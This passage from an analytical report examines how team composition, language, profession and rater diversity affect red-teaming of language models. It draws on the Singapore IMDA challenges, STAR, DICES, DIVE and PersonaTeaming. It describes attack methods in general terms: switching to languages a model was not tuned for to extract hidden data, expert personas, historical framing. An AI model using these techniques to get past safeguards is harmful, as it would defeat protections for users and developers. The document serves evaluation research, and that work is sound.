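A smaller exercise in Singapore provides better evidence because participants did the same tasks in two languages. In November 2024, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how they looked for cultural bias in four models, with each national team testing three. They behaved like ordinary users and flagged any reply they considered biased. Annotators then accepted or rejected each flag.

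The teams worked for two hours in English and then for two hours in a language of their own region, according to a participants' report from the University of Tokyo (2024). Annotators accepted 408 of the 829 replies flagged in English and 927 of the 1,380 flagged in the regional languages. The table shows the acceptance rates.

| Type of bias | English | Regional languages | Difference in percentage points |
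|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 47.2% | 69.6% | 22.4 |
| Geography or national identity | 48.9% | 64.8% | 15.9 |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 55.6% | 63.8% | 8.2 |
| Wealth and social class | 46.2% | 66.2% | 20.0 |
| Specific to one country | 44.3% | 77.3% | 33.0 |
| All | 49.2% | 67.2% | 18.0 |

These percentages measure how often annotators agreed with participants, not how often the models gave biased replies. The raw counts are more useful. They show that, given equal time, the same people produced more than twice as many accepted findings when they used a regional language.

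One likely reason is that safeguards are weaker outside English. IMDA reports that models did significantly worse in other languages than in English, except in Mandarin and Hindi. But participants may also have been more fluent in their own languages, and they had two hours of practice by the second session. They did not repeat the same prompts in both languages. Different people also judged the replies, with IMDA-affiliated staff judging those in English and someone appointed by each country judging the rest. In a fairer test, half the teams would have started in their own language, and a set of prompts would have been translated in both directions.

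In December, 308 people from seven countries took part in an online round. They flagged 3,104 replies, and annotators accepted 1,887 of them (61%), almost the same rate as for the experts (60%). The experts had about 25 accepted findings each and the online participants about six. Online participants could log in whenever they liked over 12 days, and some may have stayed only a few minutes, so we can't conclude that experts are four times as good. We also can't tell from these counts how many of the online findings the experts had missed.

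IMDA ran another challenge in January 2026, in which more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to make simulated apps leak protected information. Success meant obtaining a specific hidden item, so it did not depend on opinions about what counts as harmful. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that apps tended to leak sooner in languages their developers had not tuned them for. In its most striking example, a participant needed more than an hour to get the information in English but got it immediately in Khmer. This example involved one person and one app, and apps sometimes gave different replies to the same prompt, so luck may have exaggerated the difference.

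### Language, local knowledge and nationality

The Singapore results are a strong reason to hire people who can test in the languages a system's users speak. They are much weaker evidence for hiring by nationality, because every comparison between languages used the same testers. If a Thai tester finds more problems in Thai than in English, their nationality cannot explain the difference.

Testing a Thai bank's chatbot also required people who could write Thai, whatever their nationality. The chatbot was supposed only to explain staff benefits. Testers questioned it in Thai, Thai written in the Latin alphabet, English, and a mixture of English and Thai. In one Thai-language test, it named particular shares in a way that people could take as investment advice, an IMDA official told GovInsider (*Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, 2026).

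Recognizing some failures requires local knowledge as well as language skills. In one English conversation from the 2024 exercise, a model wrote a dialogue among three Singaporean prisoners and gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. Only someone familiar with the names and with Singapore's ethnic stereotypes would notice the problem. In a Thai conversation, a model accepted an insulting explanation of an idiom about older women. The idiom usually describes someone clever or experienced, but a person with only textbook Thai might not know that.

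A foreigner who has lived in Singapore for twenty years might spot the prisoners' names when a Singaporean who grew up abroad does not. Nationality is still a reasonable guide to this sort of knowledge, and it can be more useful than interview questions when the employer does not know what to ask. IMDA's organisers, for example, began with categories from a benchmark designed around US biases. At the preparatory workshops, Indian participants asked to test for caste bias, Vietnamese participants explained that age bias in their country often works against the young, and South Korean participants added physical appearance. These participants changed what the exercise would look for before anyone tested a model, and a count of failures found per person does not include that contribution.

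IMDA's records may already be enough to separate the effect of language from that of nationality. The Malaysian and Singaporean teams both tested in Malay, and both ranked race, religion and social class as their main concerns. If they found mostly the same biases, a second nationality added little once the language was covered, but if they found different ones, local knowledge mattered too. IMDA gives examples from both teams, but its quantitative results do not show how much their findings overlapped.

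### Clinicians and engineers

Professions raise the same question as nationalities, since a nurse and an engineer differ in both what they know and how they search. For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) formed teams from 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals. The participants wrote 376 prompts based on realistic medical work, such as planning a treatment or summarising a patient's notes. The researchers ran every prompt on four versions of ChatGPT, and six reviewers with medical training checked the replies.

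Of the 1,504 replies, 303 (20%) were inappropriate. About half of these contained false information, a third were biased, 24% could have harmed a patient and 10% breached privacy, with some replies in more than one category. At least one of the four versions gave an inappropriate reply to 178 prompts, but all four did so for only 12. A team that tested a single version would have missed many of these failures, regardless of who was on it.

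Some of the failures took a clinician to spot. One model ruled out a type of heart attack because the patient's ECG looked normal, but a reviewer pointed out that the characteristic change can take hours to appear. An engineer could have caught other failures as easily as a clinician. For example, a model told a doctor that a pregnant patient whose last period began on 1 September was due on 30 November.

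Finding still other failures depended on the method. When the researchers changed only a patient's race in otherwise identical prompts, models recommended pain treatment after a fall for white patients but omitted it for Black patients. An engineer could automate thousands of such comparisons, but someone has to know that pain treatment belongs in the plan. By combining their skills to solve the problem, rather than just pooling their separate findings, engineers and clinicians could find a failure that neither group would be likely to find alone.

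Chang and colleagues present their results by type of failure, type of request and version of ChatGPT, but not by the profession of the person who wrote the prompt. Their figures therefore cannot show whether the mixed teams found more failures than 80 clinicians would have. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, describes an exercise that combined clinicians, computer scientists and bioethicists, and credits this diversity with "a more comprehensive identification" of weaknesses. That may be true, but its account of the exercise gives no result from a single-profession team for comparison.

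### Testers chosen for their background

Some organisers now recruit people because of the groups they belong to. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes a search for harmful output from image generators. The second round involved communities in sub-Saharan Africa, and Aroyo and Smith-Loud expected such contributors to help find rare problems that standard testing may miss.

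*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports on an exercise with 20 members of stereotyped groups. Each had 45 minutes, although one stopped ten minutes early. They made 82 attempts to elicit harmful output, of which 52 (63%) succeeded, 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed. The time limit makes effort much easier to compare than in the Anthropic or DEF CON exercises.

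This 63% is not directly comparable with the 35% at Anthropic because the two exercises used different models, tasks and definitions of success. To find out what group membership contributed, researchers would need to give outsiders of similar skill the same 45 minutes on the same systems. They would also need judges who did not know who had written each prompt, because insiders and outsiders may differ in what they recognise as harm as well as in what they can elicit.

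Participants reported that the work was mentally demanding and took a lot of effort. An employer that always assigns insults about a group to members of that group may get better reports, but may also expose those employees to the most unpleasant material.

### How managers decide who tests what

The interviews by Ren and colleagues suggest that this already happens for other reasons. They spoke to 17 people in China who worked on or close to red teaming, only two of whom were women. One of the women said that men did most of her company's testing for AI-generated pornography at first, but some found it distressing and either left or moved to other work. Managers considered women more "stable" and gradually gave the task to them.

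That company's records would probably show that women found most of the failures involving sexual content. This wouldn't show that women are better at noticing them, because managers had decided who would look for them. Any comparison of men's and women's findings inside a company has this problem unless the company assigns tasks at random or gives everyone the same ones.

Rank also affects the results. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One interviewee said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the defenders should win to avoid trouble later. Another said managers told his team to stop its attacks after it exposed a weakness in the system's basic design. A diverse team in this position could find many failures but have few of them recorded. Because young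 people and women may be more common in low-ranking red teams, an analyst could also mistake the effects of low status for low ability.

Managers can narrow a team's search before it begins. On one four-person team, each member monitored a different part of a list of forbidden keywords, and they discussed only the words on the list. Their findings would overlap little, however similar the members were, but the whole team could miss any failure that involved none of those words. Familiarity with a model's training can also narrow the search. One interviewee said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults in the training, where the defenders expect them to look. This is a reason to include outsiders, as NIST's advice on independence also implies, but the outsiders could be of any age, gender or nationality.

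Professional experts may not know how users will react to a product. A company building a therapy chatbot consulted psychologists, whose standard questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them the same questions. The company might have learned this sooner from a few patients than from another psychologist.

These are individual accounts, and 17 interviews cannot show how common such practices are. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year of red-teaming experience. But if a company does assign tasks by gender, its records of who found what will be misleading.

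Recruitment can also produce a team that is varied in one respect and uniform in another. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created datasets or tools for red teaming. They worked in eight countries on three continents, but all had a background in computer science and 15 were PhD students. Few people from industry agreed to take part, so the sample may not represent the field. Even so, a red team with this makeup would be international but might include nobody who could judge a drug dose.

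### The missing comparison teams

The table sets out how far four of the exercises meet the conditions for a test of team composition.

| Exercise | Less varied team for comparison | Time per person | Tasks | Findings by background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | None | Very unequal | Workers chose their topics | None, because the survey was anonymous |
| DEF CON 2023 | None | Not in the published statistics | Same 21 tasks, free choice | None in the published statistics |
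| Singapore 2024, in person | None | Two hours in each language | Same five types of bias, different cultures | By language, with examples by country |
| Clinicians and engineers | None | One shared event | Participants' own medical prompts | None by profession |

Researchers have not usually classified exercises in a way that would reveal this gap. An appendix to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) classifies earlier exercises by features such as the participants' expertise, their number, and whether they worked alone or in teams, so a uniform team and a varied one can receive the same classification.

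Without a comparison team, the totals don't show how variety affected the number of problems found. Suppose a team of 80 clinicians and engineers finds 178 prompts that cause problems. If 80 clinicians would have found 190, mixing the professions reduced the total, but if they would have found 120, it increased the total by almost half. The published results are compatible with either possibility.

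The gap matters less when the employer can identify what knowledge a team lacks. The Singapore exercise shows that failures outside English are common enough to be worth looking for, and the medical exercise shows that spotting some errors requires clinical training.

An employer who cannot say what a difference in background is supposed to contribute needs a comparison team. If two candidates speak the same languages and have the same training, these exercises provide no evidence on whether choosing the one who differs from the team in age, gender or ethnicity would change which failures are found. Organisers who give everyone the same time and tasks could collect that evidence with little extra work by asking participants about their background and storing the answers under the same code number as each person's findings.

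## Who decides what counts as a failure

The totals from DEF CON and Singapore include only outputs that a judge or annotator accepted. The rater who decides whether an output counts as a failure need not be the person who found it. If a tester gets a chatbot to joke about an ethnic group's cooking, one rater may record a failure where another sees harmless banter.

Diversity can help with judging outputs even when it doesn't help with finding them. Suppose testers who think alike collect 100 doubtful outputs. One panel of raters counts 40 of them as failures, and a more diverse panel counts the same 40 plus five more. With the second panel, the developer learns of five more failures without anyone trying a new prompt.

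### How STAR matched raters to groups

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a red-teaming exercise that separated searching for failures from judging them. In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot, trying to make it break its developer's content rules, and 286 people judged the results. Many people did both jobs, but never on the same conversation. Judging took about as long as red teaming, at 1,622 hours compared with 1,614.

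For each conversation, a program filled in a template with the rule to break, the level of aggression and the type of use to imitate, such as looking up facts. The red teamer chose a topic before starting. When the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the template also specified a group to target, defined by race, gender or both, such as Black women. Members of the targeted group carried out half of these attacks and outsiders the other half.

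The instructions shaped what people explored. Gender stereotypes and racial bias were the most common themes, as intended. The random assignment of groups also showed that the chatbot produced stereotypes about some groups of non-white women more readily than about white men. A developer could get this benefit by giving its existing testers the same instructions.

Two raters then judged each conversation. They were usually members of the targeted group, but medical professionals judged medical conversations and fact-checkers judged those on public affairs. Each rater chose one of four verdicts, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained it in writing. If the two verdicts were at least two steps apart, a third rater read the conversation and both explanations before giving a third verdict.

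These arbitrators usually weighed the arguments instead of just taking a side. For example, they discussed whether a story that depicts a stereotype also promotes it. Weidinger and colleagues kept all three verdicts, so a dissenting view stayed on record. They cite the quality of the written reasoning as evidence for arbitration, but they do not test whether arbitration gives better verdicts than a simple vote.

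### Members of a group and outsiders

To measure the effect of matching, Weidinger and colleagues also gave some conversations to raters from outside the targeted group. The table compares group members with outsiders in both jobs.

| Measure | Members | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% |
| Hate-speech conversations judged to break the rule | 50% | 41% |
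| Stereotype conversations judged to break the rule | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference in judging hate speech was statistically significant. For the two rules together, the paper gives a rate of 45% for members but three different rates for outsiders: 30% in the text, 39% in a table and 38% in an appendix. The true rate for outsiders is probably close to 41%, since that is their rate for each rule separately. The overall gap would then be about four percentage points, not the 15 implied by the text.

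Membership thus made some difference to how people judged and no clear difference to how successfully they attacked. Members and outsiders may still have found different failures, but Weidinger and colleagues do not report how much the two groups' findings overlapped.

Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot let a user's offensive remark pass unchallenged. A panel of only members could therefore miss some of what outsiders would report.

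A higher rate of objections also does not prove that a group's members are right. Weidinger and colleagues treat lived experience as a form of expertise and argue that affected people should have priority in judging offence against their own group. This is persuasive when the harm lies in how members experience a remark, but less so when the dispute is about what "promotes" means in the rule, because an outsider can interpret a rule as well as a member.

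### How far groups differ

STAR compared members with outsiders but had only two or three raters per conversation, and researchers need far more to compare many groups on the same material. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides far more, though most projects at the time used three to five raters per item. In one part, 123 people in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. In the other, 173 people in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

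*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), an analysis of these ratings, found no effect of ethnicity by itself, but did find differences when ethnicity was combined with other factors, such as gender. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. An employer that recorded both groups as "Asian" would average out much of the difference.

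Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, extended this approach to images with a dataset called DIVE. They selected 1,000 prompt-image pairs from Adversarial Nibbler, the public search for harmful images, favouring those on which earlier raters had disagreed. Their 637 raters, all in the United States or Britain, were split roughly equally among 30 demographic groups, defined by two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. Each pair received about 32 ratings.

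Raters scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The table gives the chance that a rater from the first group scores an image higher than a rater from the second, with ties counted as half. If the groups did not differ, every figure would be 50%.

| Groups compared | Harmful to the rater | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 55% | 52% |
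| Black and white raters | 57% | 53% |
| Ages 18–27 and 44 or over | 50.3% | 50.2% |

These differences are real but modest, and they shrink when raters think about other people. White raters' average score was 0.77 out of 4 for harm to themselves and 1.15 for harm to others, close to Black raters' average of 1.20 for harm to themselves. Asking about harm to others may therefore recover part of what a uniform panel misses, though similar averages do not mean the two groups object to the same images.

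People within a group also disagree a great deal. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, women scored 0.25 with each other and 0.24 with men. Black raters scored 0.26 with each other and 0.23 with everyone else. Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with each other more than any other combination of age and ethnicity did, but they still scored only 0.33. One Black rater on a panel is therefore a poor guide to what other Black raters would think.

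*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) measures how well demographic groups predict a rater's general strictness. Age, gender and ethnicity together explained 8.9% of the variation between raters in the DIVE dataset, and about 5% on average across eight datasets. Groups could still differ more over particular subjects. For example, a group that is no stricter than others overall could consistently object to one kind of joke.

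### How a vote loses a failure

Recruiting varied raters achieves little if the developer combines their ratings in a way that hides the differences. Suppose ten raters, two of whom belong to an ethnic minority, score three replies from 0 (harmless) to 4 (completely harmful). The developer counts a reply as a failure only if most raters object to it or its average score is at least 2.

| Reply | Minority raters' scores | Other raters' scores | Raters who object | Average | Recorded |
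|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about the minority | 4, 4 | All eight give 0 | 2 of 10 | 0.8 | No |
| Joke about lawyers | 4, 0 | One gives 4, seven give 0 | 2 of 10 | 0.8 | No |
| Threat of violence | 4, 4 | All eight give 4 | 10 of 10 | 4.0 | Yes |

The two jokes have the same total, although every minority rater objected to the first and the objections to the second have no pattern. The developer can't tell these cases apart from the totals alone.

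A larger panel is more likely to miss the minority's objection. If a fifth of all available raters belong to the minority, and all of them but nobody else objects to the first joke, a random panel of five has a 6% chance of recording the objection. For a panel of 25, the chance is below 0.1%. Recruiting equally from each group does not solve the problem either. In a pool like DIVE's, each of the five ethnic groups supplies only a fifth of the votes, so any of them can be outvoted.

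In a real example from Saakyan and colleagues, all five raters from countries with more traditional values objected to a post criticising the Roman Catholic Church, but none of the eight raters from countries with more secular values did. A majority vote among these 13 people would pass the post. The researchers estimate that in most of the datasets they could test, about 10% of items were probably considered unsafe by exactly one of four broad cultural groups.

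Rastogi and colleagues simulated the small panels that developers normally use by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then averaging each set. The South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 images as biased that everyone else passed, out of 450 images in that category. But each ethnic group had only about six ratings per image, so the simulation kept drawing from the same few people and could not show whether other members of the group would agree. Repeating the simulation with randomly formed groups of the same size would show how many such disagreements arise by chance.

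DICES shows that a varied crowd can also report fewer failures than specialists. In 30% of the 350 conversations, in-house safety experts judged the conversation unsafe while the crowd's majority judged it safe. The reverse happened in 4%. Majority voting may be part of the reason, since a third of all individual ratings were "unsafe" but didn't affect the result where they fell short of a majority.

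DIVE found the opposite pattern, with trained raters often passing images that the varied raters considered biased. But Rastogi and colleagues had deliberately chosen disputed images. For 366 of the 1,000 images, all five trained raters had already disagreed with the person who reported the image, so DIVE exaggerates how often trained raters miss something.

### More raters, more disputes

The obvious remedy, recording anything that any rater or group objects to, also records people's mistakes. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters in the smaller DICES set for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. They found much more disagreement in a diverse pool and say that researchers still need better ways to separate sincere differences from noise.

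Some of the noise comes from misunderstanding the task. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple set of rules to each DICES rater's verdicts. Some raters had marked a conversation unsafe because the user was offensive, although their job was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, a case the instructions did not settle. Better training would deal with the first problem and clearer instructions with the second, without requiring a different mix of raters.

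Other disputes remain even when everyone has understood the material. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied social-media posts that three people had each labelled hateful, offensive or normal. In 43% of the disputed posts they tested, the raters disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. Most pairs of raters who disagreed this way had highlighted much the same words as their reason, so careless reading probably doesn't explain the disagreement. A red team that counts both labels as failures would record a failure in these cases whichever label it chose.

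The table shows the tradeoff between losing real failures and accepting false reports under different rules. The hypothetical panel has 25 raters, five from each of five groups. Each rater mistakenly objects to a harmless reply 10% of the time. All five members of one group object to a certain joke, and the other 20 raters object to it only by mistake.

| A failure is recorded if … | Chance of recording a harmless reply | Chance of recording the joke |
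|---|---|---|
| Most of the 25 raters object | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Most members of any one group object | 4% | 100% |
| Any rater objects | 93% | 100% |

Voting by group works well here, but its advantage depends on having few groups with enough people in each. With 30 groups of three, it would record 57% of harmless replies as failures. It also works less well when a group is divided, as the groups in DIVE usually were. If each member of the offended group had only a 60% chance of objecting, the rule would catch the joke about 69% of the time. Consulting only the group that the joke is about, as in STAR, would reduce the chance of recording a harmless reply as a failure to 0.9%.

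The same problem affects the estimate that 10% of items are unsafe to one cultural group. Saakyan and colleagues accept groups with as few as three raters, so under their formula an item qualifies if two of three raters in one group object and none of the three in another group do. That split could easily happen by chance. Under a stricter threshold, the estimate falls to about 3%.

Reliable comparisons therefore require many raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that for one measure on DICES, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for individual raters' habits. Few red teams could afford 100 raters for every output, but they could reserve large panels for disputed outputs that might do serious harm.

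### When a check can replace a vote

This expense is unnecessary when a program can determine whether the system failed. If a tester tries to extract a hidden credit card number, as at DEF CON, software can compare the output with the number, and the result does not depend on anyone's age or ethnicity. Varied raters would therefore add nothing, although varied testers might still find more ways to extract the number.

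Research on data labelling supports this distinction. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) notes that one person's label may be enough for objective tasks such as identifying parts of speech. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that demographic attributes do not consistently explain disagreement on less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are. Even on charged subjects, the link can be weak. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found generally small associations between raters' demographics and how they labelled harmful posts about US elections.

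Judgements that require expertise fall between these extremes. A pharmacist can check a drug dose against a reference book, and a second pharmacist of a different nationality should reach the same answer. But experts can disagree about values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI replies to messages about mental health. They had trained together on the scoring guide, but their agreement was poor on all eight measures, and they differed more over replies about suicide than about attention disorders.

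The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a reply made the AI's limits clear. One gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5, and explained afterwards that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. When the second gave a 4, the first almost always gave a 2, so the average of 3 matched neither view.

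This dispute would be clearer if the developer asked separately whether a reply includes the reminder and whether leaving it out should count as a failure. A program could check most replies for the reminder, and the developer could then put the second question to a panel whose members hold different professional views. Choosing psychiatrists of different ages or ethnicities would not settle the dispute.

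## Personas and mixed AI models in place of varied people

In automated red teaming, one AI system writes test prompts, another answers them, and usually a third judges the answers. This is much faster than testing by hand, and a trained attacker model described in *GPT-Red* (2026) had a higher success rate than human red teamers on one set of challenges. But an automated tester has no profession, age or nationality, so a developer that wants variety has to add it by telling one model to play different people or by using several models.

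### Telling a model to play someone

*Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tried the first approach. It builds on RainbowPlus, a program that uses a language model to rewrite harmful requests from a public list to suit a type of risk, such as discrimination, and a style of attack, such as misspelling. The paper's method, PersonaTeaming, adds a description of a person and tells the model to rewrite the request as that person would.

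The researchers wrote four personas themselves. Two were "red-teaming experts" (a political strategist and a historical revisionist), described by their professional background and behaviour. The other two were "regular AI users" (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor), whose descriptions also included details such as ethnicity, religion and wealth. As the mother, for example, the model asked how to argue for keeping a gun at home despite legal restrictions, and got an answer that counted as unsafe. In another version of the method, the model invents a persona for each request, scores how well the new and current personas suit the request, and keeps the higher-scoring one.

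Each version ran for 200 rounds of ten prompts. GPT-4o wrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers. A longer paper, *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), kept GPT-4o as writer and judge but tested six models from three families. In the table, the success rate is the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer, and word variety is higher when prompts share fewer words.

| Version | Success rate, 2025 | Rounds with any success, 2025 | Word variety, 2025 | Success rate, 2026 | Word variety, 2026 |
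|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 11% | 44% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 60% | 0.49 | 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 78% | 0.51 | 26% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 45% | 0.60 | 14% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 40% | 0.54 | 13% | 0.63 |
| Invented experts | 23% | 47% | 0.62 | 22% | 0.63 |
| Invented users | 15% | 46% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.67 |

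The expert personas clearly raised the success rate. The two fixed user personas helped slightly against GPT-4o, but across six models they did slightly worse than RainbowPlus alone. Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's stated motives make attacks succeed, while details of its everyday life make the wording more varied. This is a guess based on a few personas that differed in many ways at once. Neither paper tested an equally long instruction that didn't describe a person, so some of the gain may come from giving the model more material.

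The historical revisionist persona did best by setting requests in earlier eras, which was already one of RainbowPlus's attack styles. The persona's effect was therefore closer to using a good existing method more often than to adding a new kind of tester.

The invented experts also gained much less over RainbowPlus alone when measured by the number of rounds with a success. With 2,000 prompts per version, they roughly doubled the number of successes, from about 220 to about 460, but succeeded in only six more rounds, 94 compared with 88. The yoga instructor had more successes than RainbowPlus alone but in fewer rounds, although the 2025 paper's text says that every persona improved on both measures. Two rounds can expose the same weakness, so counting rounds is not the same as counting distinct failures, but the comparison shows how easily a success rate can rise without the prompts finding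 much that is new.

### Different wording and different failures

The word-variety score is one minus Self-BLEU, which measures how many words each prompt shares with the others. Suppose a tester asks a medical chatbot three questions:

1. What is the right dose of ibuprofen for a child?
2. What is the right dose of warfarin for a child?
3. How much ibuprofen can my toddler take?

The first two questions share nine of their ten words, so the score treats them as near duplicates, but they could expose two separate errors. The first and third share only "ibuprofen" and could easily expose the same error. A team that asked the same question about 300 drugs would score very low for variety but might find dozens of failures.

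Another common measure, according to *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates the distance between lists. The first and third questions would score as similar, but the second would probably score as similar to them too. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* proposes rewarding variety in attack goals instead. That is an improvement, but it still covers only what the tester was trying to do and leaves out what the tested system did.

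Deng and colleagues also devised their own measure of variety. They compared each successful prompt with the most similar unsuccessful one to isolate the change that made the difference, then calculated how much these changes varied. The changes varied most with invented users, scoring 1.11 compared with 0.92 for RainbowPlus alone. But two different changes in wording can get past the same weak safeguard.

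An attacking model can also become more successful while its attacks become less varied. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a model to attack another and rewarded it only for succeeding. Over each of three training runs, its success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, while the spread of its attacks on any one topic shrank to just over 60% of its starting value. In two of the runs the spread grew at first, so a developer that checked variety only once, early in training, would have wrongly concluded that it was increasing.

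In a small experiment in *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), one improved agent found five successful attacks, all of the same type. Three simpler agents with different settings shared the same kind of task and found two successful attacks, each of a different type. The ranking can therefore depend on whether one counts attacks or types of attack. The numbers are far too small to show which arrangement is better, and the single agent also had a better design.

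To measure what a persona adds, a developer would have to group the unsafe answers by the weakness behind them and compare the weaknesses found with and without the persona. Neither PersonaTeaming paper did this, so their scores cannot show how many more weaknesses the personas found.

### When red teamers write the personas

For the 2026 paper, Deng and colleagues also watched 11 professionals who evaluate and red-team AI systems. The participants spent about ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand, ten using a menu of risks and attack styles, and thirty writing personas and editing the prompts the tool produced from them. They thought aloud as they worked.

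Ten of the 11 participants wrote a persona based on themselves, usually including hobbies and personal background. When they invented someone else, they focused on skills. One participant created a spy who spoke three languages and had posed as an English teacher in Moscow. Participants were more reluctant to escalate towards harmful content when writing in the first person. One said, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back".

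If this is generally true, an employer that hires people for their backgrounds and tells them to test "as yourself" may get milder attacks than if it let them write as a character. However, the participants chose when to write in each voice, and their invented characters tended to have skills more useful to an attacker. A proper test would give people the same character and randomly assign the voice.

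Participants who edited more of the tool's prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). One person wrote four personas, made nine edits and succeeded four times. The person who wrote the most personas made three edits and never succeeded. There were only 11 participants, with half an hour each, so this may just mean that writing personas left less time for attacking. Everyone used the three methods in the same order, so the study cannot separate the benefit of personas from the benefit of practice.

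Every participant was surprised by some of the prompts the tool made from their own personas, and several found unrealistic prompts useful when they were stuck. But one said that most of the prompts sounded as if they were written by outsiders describing a group rather than by its members.

### How well personas match people

An earlier, larger study found the same thing. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people in the United States. Some people answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then checked which set of answers was closer to those the models gave when assigned personas.

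The result depended on the group and the question. When asked what life was like for someone with impaired vision, the personas were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. When GPT-4 played a person with impaired vision and was asked about immigration, it mentioned being unable to see the border. The researchers found no such pattern when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive. The personas' answers also varied less than people's. When sorted into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 usually covered only three.

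More recent models still have this problem. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) split each person's answer to a survey question into the average answer and that person's difference from it. Across four datasets, models given a description of the person explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in these differences. Predicting the average for everyone was more accurate in all four. In a dataset where people answered the same questions twice, 61% of the variation was stable, so most of what the models missed was not random.

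Longer descriptions helped a little. In one set of studies, the share explained rose from 0.1% with no description to 2.2% with demographic details and 4.4% with a full record of the person's earlier answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1. In a separate experiment on how people change their minds, *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that removing demographic and personality details did not consistently change accuracy.

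Personas do better at imitating the averages of whole populations. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that, in a test on a European survey, adding the name of a country raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. A persona can therefore provide some information about a group but very little about how its members differ from each other. A developer that creates ten Thai personas may get something close to ten copies of one average Thai user.

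All these studies concern opinions and survey answers. None compared the attacks a persona produces with those that real members of the group would try, which is the comparison a red team would need. A persona can be useful without being realistic, because a failure that a clumsy stereotype exposes is still a failure. The lack of realism matters when a developer treats a "nurse" persona as a substitute for a nurse, because the developer may then stop looking for the problems that only a nurse would have found. Like the methods assigned to software inspectors, a persona cannot supply missing knowledge, such as the meaning of an insult in Yoruba.

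If the aim is only to get a wider range of prompts, demographic labels may be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues also measured how many different ideas each kind of persona produced. Random descriptions, such as someone who has a cat named George and likes chicken and rice, gave the widest range on three of the four models. On the fourth, star signs and personality types did well. Demographic personas make more sense for testing whether a system treats people differently. Deng and colleagues recommend using them to check whether a model's refusals hold up when the same request seems to come from, say, a rural pensioner or a non-native English speaker.

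### How often different models make the same mistake

A developer can also get variety by using models from different companies, which may differ in knowledge as well as writing style. This helps less if the models are similar underneath.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

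| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

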